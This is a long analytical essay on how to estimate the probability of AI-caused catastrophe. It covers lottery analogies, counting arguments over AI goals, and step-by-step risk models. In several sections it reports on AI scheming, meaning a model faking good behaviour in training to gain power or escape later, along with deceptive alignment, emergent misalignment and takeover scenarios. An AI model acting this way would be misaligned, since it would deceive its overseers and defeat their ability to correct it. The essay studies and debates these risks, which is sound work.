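A very low probability can be a better forecast than 50%, even though 50% may seem like the modest answer for someone who knows nothing. In an interview from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, a speaker remarks that people who give everything a 50% chance will "never be terribly wrong" and never terribly right either. Under the Brier score, their penalty is always 0.25. Someone who gives a lottery ticket a one in 14 million chance of winning has a penalty of almost zero every week the ticket loses, which is nearly every week.

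Bensinger and colleagues are right about all of this, and their point is useful because people do answer 50% when they have no idea. But it applies equally to someone who puts extinction at 50% because AI will either kill everyone or it won't. That person should abandon the figure, but the comparison with a lottery gives no reason to raise it rather than lower it.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the lottery to distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. It is hard to predict next week's winning numbers but easy to predict that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it lands in hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. They think it is easy to predict what would happen if someone built a superintelligence soon, but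 hard to predict when someone will build one. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they point out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed account of how AI would kill everyone before they will consider the possibility. A beginner who plays against Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict where the car will end up but not which turns it will take.

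The example also shows how much a person has to know to make an easy call. Yudkowsky knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Stockfish's opponent knows that the program plays to win. Nobody has that knowledge about a future superintelligence, and Bensinger and colleagues think that trying to name its goals in advance is probably hopeless. They therefore can't predict the outcome from the goal, as one can with a driver. They have to show that almost any goal would lead to the same outcome, which is why they need the comparison with a lottery.

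Predictions that seem easy can also fail. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk lists the predictions that Yudkowsky and Soares call easy, including that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed in 1972. She lived, and they mention her near the end of their book as a reason for hope. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics implies the confidence of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares deny being completely certain. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

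Quirk has a point, though. A player with one of the ten tickets in a draw has a 90% chance of losing, and people win draws like that all the time. The 90% from MIRI's leaders must also allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, so they may be more confident about what would follow if somebody did. But even 99% would be far below the confidence that a lottery player can justifiably have about losing, or a physicist about an ice cube melting.

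### What a lottery player knows

A lottery player has three good reasons to expect to lose. The rules define which draws are possible, every ball is equally likely to be drawn, and only one combination wins the jackpot. It is much less clear that similar conditions hold for superintelligence.

Nobody has a list of the possible outcomes for AI. Bensinger and colleagues refer both to the goals an AI could have and to the states of the world it could try to bring about, which would make two different lists. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objected that describing a space of possible minds doesn't show which of them anyone could build. A complete list isn't always necessary, since a tourist who buys a lottery ticket abroad should expect to lose even without knowing how many balls are in the machine. But the tourist knows how other lotteries work, while forecasters have no earlier superintelligence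 to learn from.

An example in Yudkowsky's essay shows how much depends on the way someone lays out the possibilities. He suggested that an AI able to improve itself explosively would probably take either less than a week or more than a century to do so, because the range in between, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ computing steps, is a small target. That range is small on a scale that gives every tenfold increase the same width, but it takes up 99.99% of an ordinary scale from zero to 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky called this a naive version of his argument, and he didn't rely on it alone.

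The biggest difference from a lottery is that AI companies spend a great deal of effort on influencing how their models behave, whereas lottery companies go to great lengths to make sure that nobody can influence the draw. When people are steering a process, the number of ways it could go wrong is a poor guide to how often it does. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges objects that a related argument would seem to imply that a phone's autocorrect can't work. Autocorrect works because it doesn't pick corrections at random. If it picked them at random from 50,000 words, it would almost never be right.

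Bensinger and colleagues reply that developers can train an AI's behaviour but can't choose or check the goals behind it, much as a trainer can teach a tiger not to attack without making it care about people. Similarly, evolution selected for humans who ate well, and humans ended up liking ice cream. If this is right, developers have much less control over the outcome than their effort suggests. Even then the outcome wouldn't be random, because evolution did leave humans with a taste for sugar and fat rather than for arbitrary substances. Finding out how far AI training misses its target requires studying how AI systems turn out.

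Yudkowsky argued about this with Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in the comments on *The Problem*. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its keepers can learn from it while it is small, but their methods must work the first time they are used on a dragon that can burn the city down. Shlegeris agreed that the two situations differ but thought the methods might carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also said he would consider an AI takeover about a third as likely if people had about three years to work with AIs near human level before much smarter ones arrived. The lottery comparison leaves out their main disagreement, which is whether methods learned on weaker AIs will work on stronger ones, because practice can't change the odds of a lottery ticket.

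The share of winning tickets depends on what counts as winning. If a superintelligence took control of nearly everything but left the people on Earth alive, that would be an existential catastrophe, and Shlegeris would consider it a very bad outcome, but it wouldn't be extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the loss of human control over AI as the book's one easy call. Even if nearly every ticket led to that loss of control, a smaller share might lead to everyone's death. The AI would also have to succeed in killing everyone, and Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this would not be easy.

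### Many routes to the same end

Yudkowsky and Soares write that working out the odds of a lottery takes arithmetic and explaining why ice melts takes some thermodynamics, and that the rest of their book is meant to provide the equivalent background for AI. Their case depends on that background, not on the lottery comparison, so a critic who refutes only the comparison hasn't answered their main argument.

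That argument is that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to do things that kill people. Bensinger and colleagues describe three such reasons. An AI could use air, sunlight, water and food, or the matter in human bodies, for almost any purpose. It might want to get rid of humans because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might ignore them and build so much machinery that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months. They also reject the idea that an AI would keep humans as trading partners. People replaced horses once they had cars because horses then cost more than they were worth, even though economists have long argued that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade.

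If this is right, a forecast doesn't require counting tickets. A geographer who knows which way the land slopes can predict that rain falling almost anywhere in a river's basin will reach the same sea. The convergence argument tries to show that different paths similarly lead to extinction. It is much better than an appeal to ignorance because people can examine its steps and look for exceptions.

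One weakness of this argument is that a tendency towards the same result can also make unfamiliar minds more like humans. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that aliens would have no sense of humour, because only a tiny fraction of possible minds have one. A reader answered that useful traits will be common among minds, so humans probably share many of them. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that there are many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves. Neither side could settle this by measuring the fraction, because the answer depends on which traits are useful and how minds come to have them.

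The three routes also share a starting point, an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity that doesn't care whether people live. Suppose developers have a 40% chance of making a superintelligence care. If they succeed, all three routes are closed, so together the routes can't bring the probability of extinction above 60%, and adding more routes of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit. Quirk's doubts are about this starting point. He accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less convinced that it would decide to, or that it would fail to serve the people who made it. He still thinks nobody should build one, and he is persuaded by a more cautious claim from the book, that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine".

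### Extinction as the rare ticket

The lottery comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, as someone showed in a forum discussion about the number of survivors. If nobody has any idea how many people will be alive after superintelligence arrives, one could treat every number from zero to 8 billion as equally likely. Only zero means extinction, so its probability would be about 1 in 8 billion, roughly 570 times smaller than the chance of winning the lottery jackpot. The probability would be smaller still if the range went up to the population of a civilisation spread across many galaxies.

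Another version gives each person an independent 50% chance of survival. The probability that all 8 billion die is then 1 divided by a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The number of survivors would almost certainly be within 200,000 of 4 billion, just as the share of heads in a very long run of coin tosses is almost certain to be close to half. It is absurd that someone who began by admitting they knew nothing about the future could predict the number of survivors to within a few thousandths of a percent.

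These are bad arguments, and the person who proposed the survivor count said so. Deaths in a catastrophe aren't separate coin tosses, because one cause can kill many people at once, and an AI that set out to kill everyone wouldn't choose the number of survivors at random. But rejecting these arguments requires knowing something about how catastrophes happen. Someone who knew only that the number of survivors could be anything would have no better reason to count AI goals and find survival rare than to count survivors and find extinction rare.

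## Can the share of disastrous outcomes be counted?

People who compare AI goals to lottery tickets and people who count possible survivors both rely on the **principle of indifference**, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one is more likely than another. If there are n such possibilities and an event happens in k of them, its probability is k/n. A detective who knows only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer would give each resident a 0.1% chance of being the murderer. If 900 of them own a car, the detective should be 90% confident that the murderer owns one.

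A **counting argument** uses this rule to conclude that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. The detective's version works fairly well because a town divides into residents in an obvious way, but there is no obvious way to divide up the things an AI might want. Wanting to help people could count as one goal or as a thousand slightly different ones, and the choice changes the result.

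### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle in 1889 that shows how much the division matters. It starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. If someone draws a chord at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

One way to draw the chord is to pick its two endpoints at random. The triangle can be turned so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. Its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

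Another way is to pick a random distance from the centre and draw the chord there. Chords get longer as they get closer to the centre, and the triangle's sides lie half a radius from it, so the chord is longer than a side if its distance is less than half the radius. The probability of this is 1/2.

One can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle covers (1/2)² of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

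All three calculations are correct, but each spreads probability evenly over something different. Spreading it evenly over midpoints produces more short chords than spreading it evenly over distances from the centre, because more of the circle's area is near the rim. The question has no definite answer until someone says how they draw the chord. Spinning a pointer twice to choose the endpoints gives 1/3. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that tossing long straws at a circle on the floor, without aiming, should give 1/2, because the answer shouldn't depend on exactly where the circle is.

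### Counting the goals that fit training

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets out a counting argument about AI goals and explains why he only partly trusts it. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers inside it) in the direction that improves its score. Suppose they reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It might do well because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. Each explanation requires a fairly specific goal.

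But the AI might want something unrelated to coins and collect them only because a good score will help it gain power later. Carlsmith calls such an AI a schemer. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, if scheming works, so far more of the goals that lead to good scores belong to schemers than to other AIs. If all these goals were equally likely, training would probably produce a schemer.

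Carlsmith counts only the goals that survive training, which allows for the developers' efforts. This is a better argument than counting every goal an AI could have. As he points out, almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories build cars all the time.

He still doubts that the surviving goals are equally likely. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals in play, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Training might favour other AIs because schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as working out what their developers want to see and watching for chances to escape. But however many steps there are, they would select against schemers only if that reasoning lowered their scores.

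Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train an AI that pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. This is not an estimate of extinction, since people might catch a scheming AI or the AI might fail.

### The argument that networks can only memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network that learns a real pattern has to give particular answers to problems it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. There are therefore many more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so a counting argument predicts that networks will memorise and never generalise.

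Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers (counting from 0 to 9,999) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible assignments of answers get all 992 right, but nearly all of them give nonsense answers to the other problems. One picked at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet real networks trained on these problems generalise to new ones. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more of the bad assignments, but they usually do better.

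Networks can represent the bad assignments. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on some of the data. These "poisoned" networks scored almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Bad networks are often very close to good ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Someone who applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest would expect dice to end up balanced on their corners.

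Belrose and Pope also consider a possible defence of the counting argument, based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that indifference is legitimate for whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a separate component that held its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, one could perhaps spread probability evenly over goals without doing the same for answers to sums. They reply that AIs learn many habits for different situations, and that people describe those habits as a goal afterwards. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

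The addition example refutes the inference from "most of the possibilities are bad" to "training will probably produce a bad one". But it doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, which would require evidence that training avoids scheming. The critics' account of goals doesn't quite provide that evidence. People who act from habit also make plans, such as booking flights to places they want to visit, and an AI that planned this well could scheme whether or not its goal was stored in a separate component.

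### Counting programs instead of answers

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger defended a corrected counting argument in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. He thinks they should have counted programs, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods. There are many more ways to write a program that follows a simple rule than one that follows a complicated rule, so a count of programs favours simple rules.

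In the addition example, suppose someone writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, and a program for addition takes 500 bits. The probability of writing it is 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. A program that memorises the training examples has to store 992 sums. Each takes about 14.3 bits, since 2^14.3 is roughly 19,999, so the list takes about 14,200 bits. Memorising programs can do anything on other problems, but this doesn't raise their total probability, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs and halves the probability of each one. Addition is therefore more likely by a factor of more than 2^13,000, and this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise.

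Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the same comments that this count still favours schemers. A memoriser has to store the right answers, but a schemer can work them out from what it knows about its developers. It would give the same answers whatever its goal, so its training data don't rule out any goal. A benign goal takes extra bits to specify, while a schemer's goal could be any random bits that follow the words "the goal is".

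Byrnes acknowledges two limits to his argument. It assumes an AI that can already deceive and plan ahead, and he doesn't think the simple game-playing agents in existing experiments can do this. It also compares programs only by length. Deception takes more computing time than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it tells. If training favours fast programs as well as short ones, honest AIs gain an advantage. Byrnes suspects this advantage could be tiny, whereas Carlsmith guesses the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

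There seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so counting them requires a **measure**, a rule for how much weight each part of a space gets. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose objected to people calling the space of possible minds enormous, and asked, "How have you established a measure on mind-space that isn't totally arbitrary?" One commenter on her essay with Pope argued that a uniquely correct measure isn't needed, because most goals differ from human values under every reasonable measure he could define.

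Another commenter replied that this argument would also seem to rule out image recognition and helpful chatbots. Naming what is in a photograph should also be rare, under many measures, among the things a network could do with it. He compared the problem to estimating a coin's bias after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible values are wrong, but anyone can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The comparison works well for properties that developers can test. It is harder to test in advance how an AI will behave once it is too powerful to correct, and the claim that friendly goals are rare under most measures is most worrying in that case.

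### What a rough count is worth

Even without a measure, Carlsmith gives some weight to how many goals a schemer could have, in what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good account of why training would avoid it. He admits that this is unprincipled and wonders whether he takes scheming seriously partly because the people around him do.

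He gives the example of a man called Bob who eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Spreading probability evenly over restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food, while spreading it evenly over cuisines gives 33%. Someone who can't decide between these methods might average the two results and say 62%. This answer is imprecise, but it would be strange to be confident that Bob avoided the Chinese restaurants.

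Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails for the same reason as the strict one, since people could also have said that there are many ways for a network to memorise. Carlsmith replies that it would have been reasonable to take memorising seriously before anyone had seen how networks behave. If Bob could choose from 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses last week and played golf, the count of cinemas was misleading, but his choice tells us little about what he likes to eat.

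This seems right, but the averaging step allows for the possibility that the rough count is irrelevant, so the count can't justify near certainty about scheming. It might justify a probability of 10% or 30%, depending on how much someone trusts it. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about training could quickly outweigh it. Similarly, if we know that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters for predicting where he will eat.

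### The debate in 2026

In May 2026, someone on an online forum applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals and set off another debate. He argued that describing a future AI by its goals is like drawing a map of something much more complicated. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times larger. Similarly, friendly goals might make up a tiny share of a list of possible goals, but friendly AIs might make up a larger share of the AIs that people would build.

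A critic answered that of the many ways to spread probability over possible minds, hardly any give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The original poster called this a counting argument about counting arguments, which has the same weakness because it treats all the ways of spreading probability as equally likely.

The critic then made a more concrete proposal, which was to consider every possible setting of an enormous neural network's parameters, stored to a fixed precision. These settings are finite in number, so they could in principle be counted. Some would produce a superintelligence, and the critic thought a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

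The poster accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but replied with an example from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce shapeless blobs of thinking tissue. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution selected for legs. He added that nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that selects for AIs that don't kill people.

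segyges makes a similar comparison with creationists, who calculate that a working protein could arise by chance only once in, say, 10⁷⁷ tries. Evolution doesn't assemble proteins from scratch, however. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so a few changes to one can produce the other. Developers also build new AIs by modifying what already works. But evolution kept legs and colour vision because they helped animals survive and reproduce. For training to select friendliness in the same way, friendliness would have to improve an AI's score more than a convincing imitation of it does.

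The critic replied that a count gives a starting estimate, which evidence about training then changes. He might put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Training on human writing would raise it to perhaps 20% once he averaged over his uncertainty, and further training might raise it to 50%. He said these were just the first numbers that came to mind.

His example shows that a low starting probability is a poor guide to what training can produce. Randomly assigned answers have about a 1 in 10^10,000 chance of getting 2,325 particular addition problems all right, which is even lower than the chance of his friendly network. Yet developers can easily train a network to get them all right, because every example contains information about addition. Training can overcome long odds when it provides evidence about the property in question. But if a friendly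 AI and one pretending to be friendly would behave identically in training, each example is equally probable for both, so by Bayes' rule training doesn't change their relative odds.

The poster accepted that counts provide some evidence, though he was drawn to Knightian uncertainty, the view that some uncertainty can't be expressed as a single probability. By the end, the two disagreed more about how well anyone understands the training that follows than about whether to count.

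### What experiments say about the measure

Researchers have tested whether counting parameter settings predicts what networks learn. The **volume hypothesis** is that, among settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up much more of the parameter space than those that don't. If so, training could find good networks simply because they fill more of that space.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on networks whose parameters could only be +1 or −1. Their basic design had 75,958 parameters and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how accurately most of the settings that fit the training data would classify new images of handwritten digits. The table compares these typical settings with networks of the same design that they trained by gradient descent.

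| Training images | Typical setting that fits them | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

An even spread over all possible answers predicts about 10% accuracy in every row, the same as guessing, so these results count strongly against it. An even spread over parameter settings does much better, but it still underestimates the accuracy that gradient descent achieves. The gap shrank with more data in most of the tests Pakman and colleagues ran.

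Even this measure doesn't work for every network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth. Good settings are then not the most common ones, and gradient descent has to find them.

Belrose has also measured shares of parameter space, despite her objections to counting. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random parameters would reproduce the behaviour of one small language model with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Training still produced that model, so a tiny share of parameter space doesn't mean that training is unlikely to reach an outcome. Scherlis and Belrose also found that a poisoned image network took up less of the space than a normal one,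 and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same pattern. These measurements don't depend on the principle of indifference, because developers draw a network's starting parameters at random from a known distribution.

All of these results are about accuracy, though, and an AI can be accurate and still have the wrong goal. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the right and ignored the coin. When they placed the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to get it, even though countless bizarre goals also fitted those levels.

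*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar failures in agents that did well when the intended goal and a substitute called for the same behaviour. When the two goals conflicted, some agents pursued the substitute, although nobody had used it in training. Whether they did so depended on the training method and the mix of levels. In these experiments, the substitute was a simple goal that closely matched the intended one, rather than a random draw from all possible goals.

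A general theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if two very different goals would lead to the same behaviour throughout training, training *may* produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this, so it supports the worry behind the counting argument but not any estimate of the share of disastrous outcomes.

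Recent work on language models suggests a different list of possibilities. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security holes, can make it express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect, which is a reason to distrust anyone's intuitions, including optimistic ones, about which goals training favours.

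*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the effect by proposing that a language model learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model play a more malicious character. If the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broad misbehaviour disappears even though the code is the same.

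If they are right, a count should cover characters from human writing instead of all possible goals. Kindness and honesty are common among those characters but rare among arbitrary goals. Belrose had raised a related idea when she asked whether AIs that learn from similar data might end up with similar values. But human writing also contains villains. When researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Those stories made paperclips an obvious choice, even though they would have almost no probability if all goals were equally likely.

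Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and whether the underlying network could have aims of its own. They also expect the answers may change as training methods change. A superintelligence that learned mainly from trial and error, and only a little from human writing, might have goals that we couldn't predict by counting human characters.

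## Does breaking the question into steps give a better number?

A forecaster can list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power for their own ends cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His steps end with humanity losing power for good, which need not mean extinction.

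### Carlsmith's six steps

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
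| AI that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Small increases in the steps are enough to double the original total. If the first five probabilities rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the total is 10.4%.

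Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six at 60% each multiply to less than 5%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim like the third one is nearer 60% or 80%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, his total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The steps are more useful for finding out where people disagree. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares gave his own figures for a three-step version of the argument. Carlsmith had 65% for the arrival of the technology, 35% for the difficulty of alignment and 20% for the loss of human power, or about 5% in total. Soares had 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. His figures for the three steps are 1.3, 2.7 and 4.8 times Carlsmith's, which makes his total about 17 times higher. They disagree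 most about the last step, which concerns what misaligned AI could do once people deployed it.

Soares expects such an AI to be able to design tiny machines that spread into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that AI takeover scenarios are harder to construct without such technology, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious AI failures and tighten the rules after each one. He points out that $1 trillion of damage equals only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than it would take to end human power.

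A group of superforecasters later went through the same six steps. Their figures were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Compared with him, they thought people were more likely to build dangerous AI and society was much more likely to stop it. Their 40% for the last step is partly a judgement about values, since it concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power to AI. Skill at forecasting doesn't obviously help with that.

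### Why the product may be too low

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but their estimate for the whole chain was 1%. The two needn't match, because a group's typical answers to six questions may come from six different people. But critics of step-by-step estimates would also expect the multiplied figure to be lower.

The main critic of this approach is Yudkowsky, who wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* during the 2016 American primaries. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures. Trump won the nomination.

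Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to imagine how different the race would look if Trump had already won the early stages. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was an even chance that Republican voters would take to Trump. If they did, he had a 90% chance at every stage, and if they didn't, he had a 10% chance. Each stage considered alone then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But his actual chance of passing all six is

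0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

Passing the first stage is strong evidence that voters like him, so it raises the probability of passing the second from 50% to 82%. Multiplying the right probabilities for each stage would also give 27%, but people find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough on the basis of events they have only imagined.

Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid giving very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. Someone who gives every stage 80% will get an overall probability of 26% with six stages and 7% with twelve. If they split an 80% stage into two equally likely stages, they should give each about 89%, which can feel overconfident.

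Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had already made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is fair, because one election is weak evidence about a method, and events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty.

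Carlsmith tried to allow for this criticism. His probabilities are conditional, and he rewrote the argument in three steps and also as a list of reasons to expect survival. Every version gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe, but he had adjusted the figures to agree, so their agreement is only a weak check. He also argues that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things it depends on. This is a good reason to keep the steps, even for someone who doesn't trust the probability they multiply out to.

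### More than one route

A list of steps also leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without fitting all six steps. His estimate also excludes people misusing AI that does what they tell it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could kill everyone, or nearly everyone, by who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. They point out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive.

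That is true by definition, but it doesn't make any of the five likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing routes can inflate an estimate, just as listing steps can shrink one. Someone who gives 20% to each of five independent routes gets a total of 67%. If they split the same routes into ten and give each 20%, the total rises to 89%, although nothing about the world has changed.

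A single step can also happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform human scientists because it would have many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. If so, a sceptic has to doubt all of them, so a high probability for that step may be reasonable.

Soares goes further and argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his view, someone has to find a way of using AI that stops others from destroying the world with it. Researchers have to solve alignment in time, and do much of the work before they have a very capable AI to study. The organisation that builds the AI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Someone who gave each of these three conditions a 40% chance would put survival at about 6%. Soares puts the chance of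 ruin above 90%.

His list is open to the same objection as Carlsmith's, with the opposite effect. Someone who tends to answer 60% to every question would put the chance of disaster below 5% if given six steps to disaster, and the chance of survival below 5% if given six steps to survival, even though the two should add up to 100%.

Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, since a society able to meet one could probably meet the others. He therefore thinks the probability of survival can't be lower than the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. But he considers humanity very incompetent, and cites the American government's response to COVID as an example. One reader objected that Soares takes it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and doesn't list this as an assumption. Carlsmith lists it and gives it a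 probability of 40%.

The choice between the two lists depends on whether people can recover from a failure. If they can contain an accident caused by a misaligned AI, several more things have to go wrong before there is a catastrophe. If they can't recover from the first serious failure, everything has to go right to avoid catastrophe. People who disagree about this will reach very different totals even if they are equally careful with their probabilities.

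### Averaging uncertain guesses

Carlsmith multiplied a single best guess for each step. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, tried to include the uncertainty in such guesses. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six similar steps, assuming that someone eventually builds AGI. The product of their average answers was 18.7%. When he asked them directly for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, the average was 23.2%. For the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The estimates were modestly lower when people went step by step.

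Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers, and he repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline estimate was 1.6%.

Many of the results were low because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer keeps the product low however high the others are. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product unchanged.

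The average can be high even when most of the results are low. Suppose there are two steps, and half of the people say 90% to each while the other half say 10%. Picking an answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers, 50% and 50%. Including the uncertainty spreads out the results without lowering their average.

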